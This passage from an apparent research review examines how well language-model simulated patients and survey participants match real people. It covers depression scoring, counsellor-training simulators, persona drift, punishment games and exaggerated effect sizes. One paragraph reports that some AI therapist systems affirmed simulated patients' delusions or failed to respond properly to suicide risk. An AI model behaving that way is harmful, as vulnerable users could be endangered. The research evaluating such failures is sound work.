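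The severity test was misleading in a different way. The software placed 42% to 61% of patients with a real profile in the correct severity band, but only 20% to 26% of those with a stated severity. A quarter of the patients with a stated severity were labelled severe, so the software would have scored about the same by calling everyone severe. In almost every interview with a patient labelled mild, moderate or moderately severe, it placed the patient in a higher band than the label.

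The software's measured accuracy halved, although the software had not changed. The accuracy of the graduate students' ratings fell similarly, from 56% to 35%, on the smaller set of transcripts. The simulated patients were describing more severe depression than they were labeled with. A developer who trusted the labels might adjust the software to give lower ratings, which would make it underestimate real patients' depression.

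Uniform patients also make poor training data. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict whether someone reports thoughts of death or self-harm, the ninth PHQ-9 item, from their answers to the other eight, then tested it on real respondents.

| Total on the other eight questions | Real respondents reporting such thoughts | Prediction after training on real people | Prediction after training on simulated patients |
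|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 6.3% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 10–14 | 17.7% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| 15–19 | 38.5% | 39.7% | 73.3% |
| 20–24 | 57.5% | 68.6% | 99.1% |

A clinic using the model trained on simulated patients would underestimate how many people with mild symptoms have such thoughts; about one in 16 reported them. The model still ranked people about as well as models trained on equally small random samples of real respondents. Adjusting its predictions with answers from 1,000 other real people corrected most of the error in the percentages. Adding simulated patients to a small real training set improved the ranking, but made the predicted probabilities less accurate when the set had 100 or more real respondents.

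## Simulated patients in conversation

The interviews scored on the PHQ-9 covered one symptom at a time, so the interviewer chose the topics. In a therapy session, the patient decides much of what is discussed, and may change the subject, answer in three words or reject advice. Trainee counsellors need practice with patients who do these things, but a simulated patient with realistic symptoms may never do them.

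### Two ways to build a patient

Two designs from 2024 have become standards for comparison. *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani et al., 2024) bases its design on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which focuses on the beliefs that maintain a person's distress. CBT therapists summarise a patient's thinking in a diagram with eight parts: the patient's history, core beliefs, the rules that follow from those beliefs, coping strategies, a triggering situation, and the thoughts, emotions and behaviour it sets off. If Mara were the patient, her diagram might connect a belief that she is helpless with the rule "If I ask for help, people will see I can't cope", and then with avoiding her tutor after a bad mark.

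Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 of these diagrams, taking ideas from summaries of therapy transcripts. Patient-Ψ puts one diagram into GPT-4's prompt, along with one of six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, prone to tangents or eager to please. After the session, the trainee draws up their own diagram of the patient and compares it with the original.

Twenty mental health professionals compared Patient-Ψ with a version of GPT-4 that had only a general description of someone with depression or anxiety. On a scale from −2 to 2, they favoured Patient-Ψ by 1.3 for overall realism. One of them said talking to the plain version felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". Patient-Ψ's advantage was larger for conversational style (1.3) than for unhelpful patterns of thought (0.6), which the diagrams mainly describe. The style instructions may therefore explain much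 of Patient-Ψ's advantage, but the plain version had neither the diagrams nor the style instructions, so the study cannot separate their effects.

Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate the conversations. The professionals gave Patient-Ψ an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism, while the two models gave it 3.53 and 3.06. Unlike the professionals, both models rated the plain version as more realistic.

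*Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) lets counsellors correct a simulated patient. A counsellor describes a patient based on a past case, chats with the simulation, and praises, criticises or rewrites its replies. A language model turns each comment into a rule, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation. In pilot tests, 55 of GPT-4's 276 replies broke the rules or sounded wrong in context. Sometimes the patient hesitated when nobody had encouraged it. The researchers therefore added a step that splits each rule into yes-or-no questions, checks which ones apply, and rewrites any reply that fails. In a test on 40 moments that had caused problems, this reduced the share of awkward replies from 15% to 2.5%.

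Twenty-five counsellors then built patients in this way. They rated these patients 0.80 points higher for authenticity, on a seven-point scale, than patients built from a description alone, but they knew which version contained their rules. When five of the counsellors judged transcripts without knowing which patients had rules, the difference shrank to 0.31 points. These five also rated the patients with rules only about 2.4 out of 7 for how much they challenged the counsellor, barely higher than the patients without rules.

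Some of the counsellors' rules contradicted each other. Twelve simulated patients had rules to look for solutions, and three had rules against doing so. Both kinds of patient exist, so giving every simulated patient the same rules would lose some of the variety among real patients.

### Fourteen simulators and 1,398 human conversations

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri et al., 2026) compared simulated patients directly with human conversations, because language models had proved unreliable as judges of realism. It used 1,398 conversations related to depression, with a profile of each patient as the persona. It tested Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh with seven models each, so 14 simulators played the same patients. Another language model played the therapist. The comparison covered up to 16 messages per patient.

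| What the researchers compared | Human patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the patient's story | Over 40% of messages in the "problem" stage throughout | Most leave this stage by about turn 3 |
| Mood | Mixed, with 30–50% neutral messages | Mostly negative at first, then increasingly positive by turn 4 |
| Words per message | 18 | 64–319 |
| Variety of vocabulary, average score | 66 | 58–118 |
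| Variety of vocabulary, standard deviation | 24 | 7–10 |
| Messages with a verbal sign of depression | 34% | 50–93% |
| Such signs per 1,000 words | 24 | 6–22 |

The stages come from psychotherapy research. In the "problem" stage, patients describe their distress without much insight. In "transition" they begin to reflect on it, and in "change" they reach a new understanding or make plans. A language model assigned each message to a stage or labelled it as filler. It agreed with the majority of a panel of professionals on 80% of the messages the panel checked. The human patients often made small talk or gave neutral replies, but the simulated patients almost never did after the first turn.

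The vocabulary score is the average number of words a patient uses before repetition reduces the share of different words to 72%. Most simulators scored higher than people. Of the two that used Llama 3.1 8B, one scored lower and the other about the same. In every simulator, scores varied much less between patients than they did among people. Part of this difference in variation is probably noise in the human scores, since the measure is less reliable for short texts and people wrote far less than the simulators.

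Length also explains why more of the simulated messages contained signs of depression, even though the signs were rarer per word. These signs include absolute words such as "never", gloomy words such as "helpless", and hesitations such as "um". A 100-word message is more likely to contain at least one of them than an 18-word message. Some simulators used almost no hesitations. One used about 0.2 per 1,000 words, compared with 11 in the human conversations.

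The researchers turned each comparison into a similarity score from 0 to 100 and averaged the five scores. Patient-Ψ with Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 61.8, and Roleplay-doh with the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored lowest, at 33.3. Patient-Ψ beat Roleplay-doh with six of the seven models, and its average was 8 points higher. Larger models did not reliably score higher, and in the Llama and gpt-oss families the larger model scored lower in three of four comparisons.

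Hoang and colleagues conclude that the framework affects realism more than the model does. Their scores support this for model size but not for the choice of model in general. Averaged over both frameworks, the models' scores range from 40 to 57, a wider gap than the 8 points between the frameworks. The test may also have been unfair to Roleplay-doh, because its main strength is that an expert corrects each patient, and this is impractical for 1,398 patients.

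### How far the human conversations can be trusted

About two thirds of the human conversations in *PSI-Bench* are chats in which crowd workers sought support from other crowd workers, and the rest are transcripts of counselling conversations. *PSI-Bench* describes the whole collection as acted or crowd-sourced. Someone typing for pay may write 18 words where a patient in a consulting room would talk for two minutes, so the gap in length between simulated and human replies could be smaller with real patients.

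The therapists also differed. The human patients talked to human therapists, while the simulated patients talked to a language model that often asked several questions at once. In one published conversation, the model asked in its second message what a small step toward feeling more grounded might look like. A patient who answers this question will sound as if they are making progress. The main findings held when Hoang and colleagues used a different language model as the therapist, but that model may have asked similar questions. Having people talk to the same artificial therapist would show how much of the simulated patients' early optimism comes from its questions.

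The researchers also asked 20 mental health professionals which of two simulated patients was more realistic. The majority's choice matched the benchmark's ranking in 92% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82. But the test used only pairs at least four places apart in the ranking, and individual professionals agreed with one another only moderately (0.43 on a similar measure).

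The professionals also read only the first three messages from each patient. This was enough to notice long, polished replies, which many of them criticised, but not to judge how a patient should be doing by turn 16. They had read the human conversation first as a guide, so their choices partly reflect similarity to that conversation. The result supports using the benchmark to tell good simulators from bad ones, but it is weaker evidence about whether the benchmark's human conversations resemble therapy.

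### When each patient is plausible but the group is not

A judge who reads conversations one at a time can't notice that simulated patients never vary, just as a judge who sees single stress ratings can't. Suppose 40% of real patients are still stuck on their problem at the end of a session. One simulated patient who has moved on would then look normal, because most real patients have too. If simulated patients behaved like real ones, five out of five would have moved on about 8% of the time, and 20 out of 20 about once in 27,000 tries. A reviewer who read 20 sessions together and saw every patient move on would therefore know that something was wrong.

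Experts usually rate one simulated patient at a time. *TalkDep* (Wang, Perez et al., 2025) presents 12 simulated patients with scores from 5 to 40 on the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), which runs from 0 to 63. Three clinical psychologists designed the persona template, which specifies a life history, a way of speaking and up to four key symptoms.

For each patient, a language model then wrote five sample therapy conversations, and a second model estimated the patient's BDI-II score from them. If the estimate was within five points of the intended score, the conversations became part of the persona; otherwise the program tried again. This check ensures that a language model can recognise the severity, but that model may have the same stereotypes as the one that wrote the conversations.

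Two other psychologists talked to all 12 patients and rated them on seven qualities, with an average score of 3.92 out of 5. Fluency scored highest, at about 4.4, and humanness lowest, at about 3.6. High fluency may not be a strength here, since the professionals in *PSI-Bench* found patients less realistic when they spoke in polished, well-organised paragraphs. The two psychologists did not rate how much the patients differed from one another, so their high ratings are compatible with the low diversity of TalkDep patients' PHQ-9 answers.

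Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions*, evaluated their platform, Client101, using expert ratings and a comparison with real therapy. The platform has two GPT-4 patients, Alice with anxiety and Luke with depression. Sixteen professionals held 29 sessions with them, lasting 43 minutes on average. The researchers then compared word use in these sessions with word use in 89 real therapy sessions from an online chat service.

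| | Alice (anxiety) | Luke (depression) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated and real sessions | 15 and 42 | 14 and 47 |
| Word categories that differed | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| More frequent in simulated sessions | Family, negative emotions | Negative emotions, feeling, health, illness |
| Less frequent in simulated sessions | Negations ("no", "not") | None |
| Professionals who found the patient too robotic | 73% | 64% |

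The difference in negations fits the professionals' comments. Real clients sometimes refused a suggestion, while one professional called Alice "overly compliant". Opinions of Luke were more mixed. One professional found him as resistant and hard to work with as a real depressed client.

The other categories did not differ significantly, but the study was too small to reliably detect anything but large differences. Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues suggest equivalence tests as a next step.

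The comparison also treats 15 conversations with Alice as if they came from 15 people. Alice's persona mentions worries about her mother and children, so she talked about her family in session after session. Luke kept returning to an injured ankle, which raised his scores for health and illness. Either topic would be normal for a single client, and 93% of the professionals who talked to Alice found her account coherent and convincing for someone with anxiety, but they could not have known from one session that her next would be so similar.

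### Whether the persona lasts

A simulated patient that is convincing at first may become less so as the conversation goes on. Researchers can check this by asking the model to fill in a questionnaire about itself or by having someone else rate what it has said, but the two methods can give very different results.

*Stable Personas* used personas with different levels of ADHD. Seven models each talked about a typical workday for 18 turns with a neutral partner. At three points, the model completed an ADHD scale scored from 0 to 36, and three other language models rated the conversation on a matching scale without seeing the persona.

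| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 → 18 | Observers' rating, turn 6 → 18 |
|---|---|---|
| High ADHD | 28.2 → 28.4 | 17.5 → 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD | 16.8 → 16.8 | 13.2 → 10.8 |
| Low ADHD | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 → 15.3 | 1.4 → 1.8 |

The stable self-reports are weak evidence that the persona lasted. The persona is still in the prompt when the model answers the questionnaire, so the model can work out its answers from the prompt, whatever it has said in the conversation. The last row shows that these answers can differ widely from behaviour. Observers saw almost no symptoms in the models without a persona, yet these models reported nearly as many symptoms as they did with a moderate ADHD persona.

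The observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-intensity persona, and by 1.6 to 5.5 points depending on the model. The researchers offer several explanations besides a weakening persona. The conversation may have drifted to subjects where ADHD is less visible, or the raters may have judged long texts differently from short ones. Five psychologists' ratings of 20 texts agreed closely with the language models' ratings, but each text was a single account of a day, so the agreement may not extend to long conversations.

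The same group tested two of these explanations with simulated school students in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026). This time the raters saw only three turns at a time, so the texts they rated did not get longer. The observed symptoms still declined in free conversation, but the decline shrank by up to 97% when a script kept bringing up lectures, group work and homework.

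The model therefore still seems to have access to the persona, but it shows the persona less when the conversation moves to other topics. A trainee's conversations will be closer to the unscripted kind. Some of the decline might be realistic, because the symptoms of people with ADHD may also be harder to notice after half an hour of small talk, but neither study included people with ADHD.

A model can also sustain a persona that is inaccurate throughout. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six models play each of five women 50 times, based on published case descriptions. The women's scores on the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire (EDE-Q), which runs from 0 to 6, were known but left out of the prompts.

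| Case | Woman's own score | Average self-report, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 4.91–5.68 |
| Anorexia with bingeing and purging | 4.30 | 4.86–5.97 |
| Binge eating with night eating | 3.60 | 4.52–5.76 |
| Binge eating | 3.49 | 3.98–5.39 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.08–5.37 |

The models' scores were close for the most severe case and too high for all the others. The models varied their answers about dieting from case to case, but reported extreme concern about weight and body shape for almost everyone. Shortening the persona to a diagnosis, basic facts and the frequency of behaviours such as bingeing made very little difference. The same task with a healthy persona gave scores near zero, so the models could simulate someone without an eating disorder but not someone with a moderate one.

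Here the self-reports and the observed symptoms agreed. Three language models that read only the patients' accounts gave the patients an average score of 5.15, compared with 5.20 in the self-reports. The exaggeration was therefore present in what the patients said. However, the raters often disagreed, and they may have had the same stereotype of eating disorders as the patients.

In nine-exchange conversations, self-reported severity rose slightly, by 0.08 to 0.22 points, for four of the five models tested. The observers' ratings rose for some models and fell for others. The steep decline seen with ADHD did not recur, perhaps because the questions kept returning to situations involving food, much as the school script kept returning to homework.

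The five women's scores are an imperfect standard. Each score comes from a single questionnaire, and a case description may not contain enough information to infer it. Haase and colleagues note that no clinicians or actors played the same patients. If clinicians or actors had also given the woman with purging disorder a score near 5, the error would be partly due to the descriptions.

### What trainees learn from imperfect patients

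A simulated patient can be useful without being realistic in every way. To practise asking precise questions or assessing diagnostic criteria, a trainee needs a patient who gives sensible answers, and several professionals considered Client101 useful for this. To practise responding to a client who rejects help, a trainee needs a simulated patient that will reject it.

The 13 trainees who tried Patient-Ψ rated it above textbooks, videos and role-play with peers for improving their skills, by 1.6 on the scale from −2 to 2. But they held only two sessions with it, and the study did not measure whether their skills improved.

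Louie and Yang (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, with or without feedback from a language model, and measured their skills. The group with feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what clients said. The group without feedback did not improve at either, and its empathy declined over time, ending significantly below that of the feedback group. In interviews, participants who received feedback described learning to listen in a more client-centred way, while those who did not remained focused on solutions.

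This is good evidence that feedback helps, because trainees were randomly assigned to receive it. It is weaker evidence that the simulated patients help, since both groups used them. The comparison does not show whether simulated patients are better or worse than a fellow student playing a client, or how much their realism matters. It also does not explain why empathy declined among trainees who practised without feedback. The patients may have been too easy. If a patient accepts every suggestion and feels better by the fourth message, offering solutions early seems to the trainee to work. Randomly assigning trainees to cooperative or resistant patients would test this.

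The study measured the counsellors' skills, and better skills in role-play may not lead to better results for clients. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that the evidence linking competence in role-play to client outcomes is sparse and mixed even when people play the patients.

Their own study uses simulated patients to test AI therapists, which requires less realism. Fifteen simulated patients with alcohol problems talked to six AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, in 369 sessions. Some of the systems affirmed a patient's delusions or failed to respond properly to a risk of suicide. A developer should fix such a failure even if few real patients would phrase things the same way. But the share of simulated sessions that go wrong can't be used to estimate how often real sessions will, because that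 depends on how common such patients are and how they talk.

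## Emotional reactions and behaviour in experiments

An agent can report the same stress as a real student and still act on it differently. If Mara sometimes cancels dinner the night before an exam but her twin always does, a study of how stress affects friendships will produce wrong results even though the stress scores are right. Experiments can check for this by putting people and agents in the same situation and recording both the feelings they report and what they do. Some experiments measured people's real actions, such as giving up money or getting vaccinated, while others only asked people what they would do. The agents only produced text in all of them, so their choices had no real consequences for them.

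### Anger and costly punishment

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game about unfairness. In each of 60 rounds, the player sees someone split 30 points with a partner, either equally or keeping 16 to 20 of them. The player has 10 points and can give up a number set for that round, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the earnings of the person who made the split. Players rate how negative or positive they feel, from −100 to 100, after seeing the split and again after choosing.

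The human players were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults. The researchers wrote a persona for each of them, listing their age, gender and scores for sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity, concern for others' payoffs, depressive symptoms and autistic traits. They ran each persona on four models, none of them recent, to create 4,068 agents.

In people and in all four models, players who rated an unfair split more negatively were more likely to punish it. The strength of this link differed greatly, as did the influence of the price of punishing. The last two columns come from a program trained to predict each choice, and positive numbers mean that the factor made punishment more likely.

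| | Correlation of negative feeling with punishing | Influence of emotion | Influence of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .19 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | .73 | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .62 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .44 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | .10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. Overall, the models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped when the divider kept 16 points instead of 15, then hardly changed as the split became more unfair. A high price also weakened the path from unfairness through emotion to punishment in people, but strengthened it in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that reason before answering. These two still came closer to people overall than the other models.

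The stakes may explain part of the difference. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost a person about one US cent, while the agents had no money to lose. A fairer comparison would have included people playing for imaginary points, who might also punish more freely.

The order of the questions may also matter. When an agent rates its emotions before choosing, the rating is already in the text, so the model may pick the action that fits it. Liu and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the rating. A group of 76 people punished slightly more when they had to rate their emotions (by 0.29 standard deviations), while 66 others who solved sums instead showed no such rise. Being asked to rate emotions had a similar effect on o3-mini and a much larger one on the other three models. The researchers see this as evidence that models use emotion to make decisions.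 It also means that asking simulated agents about their mood before every decision can produce some of the behaviour under study.

Removing the personas made the agents' pattern of emotion and punishment less like people's. But the personas described how sensitive to injustice and how emotional each person was, the traits most relevant to the game. The researchers could test whether the match to a particular person mattered by giving each agent another participant's persona, as in the reassignment test described earlier.

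The models' training data probably included descriptions of this kind of experiment. The game is a version of a well-known one from a 2004 study, which found that bystanders will pay to punish unfairness. Liu and colleagues collected emotions as numbers partly so that memorised phrases would help the models less. But a model that had learned only the 2004 finding might still behave much as these did, punishing any unfair split at almost any price.

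### Angry and calculating children

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of aggression in children. Reactive aggression is an angry response to a provocation, often by a child who mistakes an accident for an attack. Proactive aggression is planned and serves a goal, such as getting another child's sweets. Fu (2026), in *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"*, used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate four eight-year-old boys: Alex (reactive), Bailey (proactive), Casey (both) and David (neither).

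Each boy went through eight scenarios 60 times. In one, a classmate called Leo bumps into him and his new shoes end up in a puddle. In another, he has to divide eight packs of sweets among his team. A language model then rated the resulting stories without knowing which type of child they described.

| Average rating, 0–10 | Alex | Bailey | Casey | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 7.3 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
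| Retaliation | 7.4 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| Sharing others' feelings | 8.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 9.0 |
| Selfishness | 6.0 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| Dominance | 7.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 1.4 |

The first three rows fit the theory, but the personas had already described these patterns. According to Alex's persona, his first thought is almost always that the other boy did it on purpose, and he scored 9.9 out of 10 for assuming hostile intent. Bailey's includes the point that a boy laughing nearby has not necessarily aimed at him, which matches a scenario where a ball hits him in the back and Leo is laughing nearby. Fu argues that the blind ratings deal with this circularity. They stop the rater from favouring one type, but the personas still contain the answers.

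The agents' behaviour is more informative where their personas don't specify it. Alex's persona does not call him selfish or domineering, qualities the theory links to planned aggression, yet he was almost as dominant as Bailey when sharing out the sweets. The model seems to have made a hot-tempered boy generally unpleasant.

Fu judged the agents against the theory, earlier research, and interviews and focus groups in which participants responded to the same eight scenarios, but did not compare the participants' answers with the agents' numerically. The agents' answers clearly distinguished the types in all eight scenarios, while the interviewees' answers did so adequately in only five. Scenarios without a provocation, such as sharing sweets, worked poorly in the interviews. Fu suggests that the personas may exaggerate the boundaries between types, or that the interviewees gave socially acceptable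 answers.

The reported effect sizes are hard to relate to real children. Alex was 4.2 standard deviations angrier than David, a gap that would leave almost no overlap between two groups of children. The standard deviation here comes from simulating one character many times, so it reflects the model's randomness rather than differences among children. People and agents did at least perform the same kind of task, since both described what they would do in imaginary situations.

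### Opinions and agreement in conversation

*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on nine small open models behave in conversation as their survey answers suggest. An inconsistent agent might say in a survey that it never changes its revision plans, then drop them as soon as a friend objects. Each agent rated its preference on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, from 1 to 5, and answered nine questions about how easily others change its mind. Pairs of agents then discussed the topic, and another language model scored their agreement from 1 to 5.

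The broad patterns were sensible in most models. In Gemma-3-12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 between agents with the same preference to 1.90 between those furthest apart. More open agents also agreed more. The detailed patterns were much less sensible:

- Two agents who both strongly liked something scored 4.8 for agreement, but two who both strongly disliked it scored only 2.6.
- Among agents with opposite preferences, the least open pairs agreed most.
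- Telling both agents to take a firm stance raised agreement slightly, even when their preferences were as far apart as possible.

The researchers ran four detailed tests on each of the nine models, and only two of the 36 results matched the predictions. However, the predictions came from theories of persuasion, and no people took the surveys and had the same conversations, so real pairs might fail some of these tests too. For example, two people who both dislike taxes may have opposite reasons. Stronger models might also do better. Still, the drift towards agreement resembles the behaviour of the Smallville characters and of simulated patients who accept every suggestion.

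Here the conversation was the behaviour, so the agents did not have to predict what they would do. But agreeing had no consequences for them, whereas a person who gives in to a friend may have to live with the decision.

### The direction and the size of an effect

Suppose a message about coping with exams lowers real students' stress by 2 points out of 100 and simulated students' stress by 8. The simulation gets the direction right but overstates the effect fourfold. This may be good enough for choosing which of several messages to test first. It would be a serious error in planning the test, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A researcher who relied on the simulated effect would recruit a sixteenth of the people needed.

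Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) found this kind of exaggeration in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, the replication of 156 experiments mentioned earlier. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 reproduced most of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The models' effects were about two to three times as large as people's on the Fisher's z scale, so a human correlation of .20 would correspond to a simulated one of roughly .38 to .54.

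Too little variation among the agents can produce such exaggeration. Researchers usually calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation within them. A 5-point difference gives an effect size of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 20, but 0.5 if it is 10. Li Ning, who led the project, offers this explanation in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. Human minds wander, while the answers from repeated calls to a model come from essentially the same respondent.

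This cannot fully explain the results of every study. When Peng's digital twins wrote about an event they could not control, their raw ratings rose three times as much as people's.

The models also produced significant effects in most cases where the human studies had found none. Cui and colleagues note that less noisy data may reveal small effects that the human studies missed. But for this to explain all the extra effects, most of the human null results would have to be missed effects, so many of the simulated effects are probably false.

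In all of these experiments, people said how they would respond to an invented situation. The studies had appeared in leading journals over the previous decade, so the models may have been trained on some of the findings. That could explain successful replications, but not cases where the models produced significant results and the original study found none. The team also adapted the materials, adding explanations where the models struggled and constraints where they kept giving identical answers. Replication rates were lower for topics such as race and gender, where, according to Tsinghua University, models tended to give ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms.

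Larger and newer models seem better at getting the direction of effects right. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of eight original effects, while a large replication with people reproduced four. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model reproduced three of nine experiments in operations management and a model ten times its size reproduced seven. Nearly every model failed to reproduce at least one experiment, most often one on how waiting time affects purchases.

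### When predicting no effect does as well

Many interventions have small effects, which a simulation can match without reacting to the intervention at all. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, therefore compare simulations with a forecast of zero effect. They reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for an archive of 70 US survey experiments, which included 156 effects hypothesised by the original researchers. The predicted and real effects correlated at .81, a strong result for ranking treatments.

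But when the researchers used an equivalence test with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed for 58 effects, while a forecast of zero for every effect passed for 72. GPT-4 passed for 16 effects where the zero forecast failed, far more than the one or two expected from a model that ignored the treatments. Its predictions therefore contained information about which treatments work, but they were on the wrong scale. Their squared error was 10% lower than that of the zero forecast before any correction, and 66% lower after the researchers rescaled them using the other experiments.

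Newer models do not necessarily exaggerate. Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in two experiments on climate norms. In one, participants learned that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. The effect on agents' intentions matched the effect on people's for three of four targets, but predicting no effect would have matched all four. The information moved people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations and the agents' by only 0.065. Each persona included the participant's answers from before the treatment, which may have made the agent stick to them.

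The model recognised one of the two experiments in all 20 attempts but failed a formal test of recalling the published percentage. A model may therefore recognise an experiment without being able to use its results.

### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

A treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so an agent can get it wrong even when most of its answers look right. If its stress ratings are accurate for untreated students and 5 points too low for treated ones, its average error is small, but its estimate of the effect is off by 5 points.

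Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of error in a climate experiment with 59,508 people from 62 countries. Participants received either no intervention or one of 11, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. The experiment then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a task that could lead to the planting of up to eight trees. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted these outcomes from each person's profile and the text of the intervention, without doing the tree-planting task themselves.

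| Average error, out of 100 points | Language models | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Individual outcomes | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Effects of the interventions | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models predicted individuals almost as accurately as regression did, but their error for the intervention's effects was twice as large. Regression had a large advantage because Li and Ji trained it on other people who had received the same intervention. No such data exist for a new intervention, so a forecast of zero effect would be a fairer comparison. The human effects are also imprecise, since each country averaged only about 80 people per condition. Some of the regression's error is therefore probably noise that no method could avoid.

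Making individual answers more realistic often made the estimated effects less accurate. Adding the real answers of six similar people to the prompt reduced the error in individual answers for all three models, but increased the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of action, the error in the effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Having the model first work out the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation lowered the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations. But a researcher who could only check untreated people's answers would have had little reason to choose this prompt.

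The models also tied action too closely to belief. The correlation between the two was .11 in people, .39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations and .75 under the prompt about values and beliefs, which assumes that one leads to the other. That prompt estimated effects best but exaggerated the link between belief and action the most. Belief and action came from separate runs, so these agents, unlike the players in the punishment game, could not simply stay consistent with an earlier answer. The model must have inferred both from the same profile in much the same way.

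Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue against climate action. The simulated beliefs and policy support generally shifted in the expected direction, but tree planting showed no consistent pattern. When they told the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes do, its estimate of the effect on action improved for one intervention, barely changed for another and became much worse for the third.

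### Vaccinations on record

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, compared simulations with two field trials that used administrative records to measure COVID-19 vaccination. A payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the held-out Swedish data, and a small cash incentive raised it by 13.3 points in rural Ghana. The models received each participant's profile and assigned intervention, then estimated the probability that the participant would be vaccinated.

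Models that had no data from the trial predicted vaccination rates that were wrong by up to 75 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies predicted that the Swedish payment would change the rate by 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. One untrained model, OLMo 2 7B, predicted that about 2% of people would get vaccinated in every group, which is the only reason its estimates of the Swedish effects seemed accurate. Training on a fifth of the trial's data brought the predicted rates close to the real ones, but the predicted effects were still no more accurate than a forecast of zero.

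GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which is closer to the published figure for the whole trial than to the 4.7 points in the test data. This may be because the paper was in its training data. But the trial is in OLMo 2's training data, which researchers can inspect, and that model did not reproduce the results.

### Personas that agree with one another

A persona should also change how an agent reacts when the situation stays the same. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 photographs of urban scenes. They combined gender, income, political leaning and personality into 24 short personas and ran each one 50 times with Qwen3-VL:8B, a small model that can interpret images. The 1,200 agents rated each scene on a five-level scale from negative to positive but did not have to act on their judgements.

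Agents with the same persona nearly always gave the same rating (98% in the median case), partly because the researchers used a very low temperature. Ratings also hardly differed between personas. On a scale from −2 to 2, low-income personas averaged −0.32 and high-income ones −0.04. Political leaning made a difference of 0.10, and gender made none. Together, the differences between personas accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

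The agents chose one of the two extreme ratings 77.8% of the time, compared with 35.3% in the human data. The simulated adults in Keough's audit did the opposite and avoided both ends of the symptom scales, so a correction that helps on one task could make results on another worse. Without a persona, the model chose the extremes less often (65% to 66%) and agreed at least as well with the human ratings, which came from five people per image.

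These results do not show how much the personas should have differed, because the researchers did not compare rich and poor or conservative and progressive human raters. Real people's ratings may also depend little on gender. But people disagreed about many of the scenes, while 50 agents with the same persona almost never disagreed with each other.

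## Effects of training, persona content and agent design

Agents often vary too little even at ordinary temperatures, so researchers have looked for causes in how developers train the models and in what the personas contain. They have measured some causes directly, for example by comparing models before and after training. Others are still mostly conjecture, including the popular idea that safety training makes simulated people too cheerful.

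### How training concentrates answers

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. This training heavily penalises it for giving a very low probability to anything people actually write, so it has to give some probability to all the common answers. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies. Most also use preference training, in which people or another model compare replies and the assistant learns to produce the preferred kind. During preference training, a model can stop giving many acceptable answers with little penalty, as long as the ones it still gives are good.

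Suppose that 45% of students rate their stress as 4 out of 5, 35% as 3 and 20% as 5. A base model that never predicted a 5 would do badly on text written by these students, but a preference-trained model could answer 4 every time and still get good ratings from its judges.

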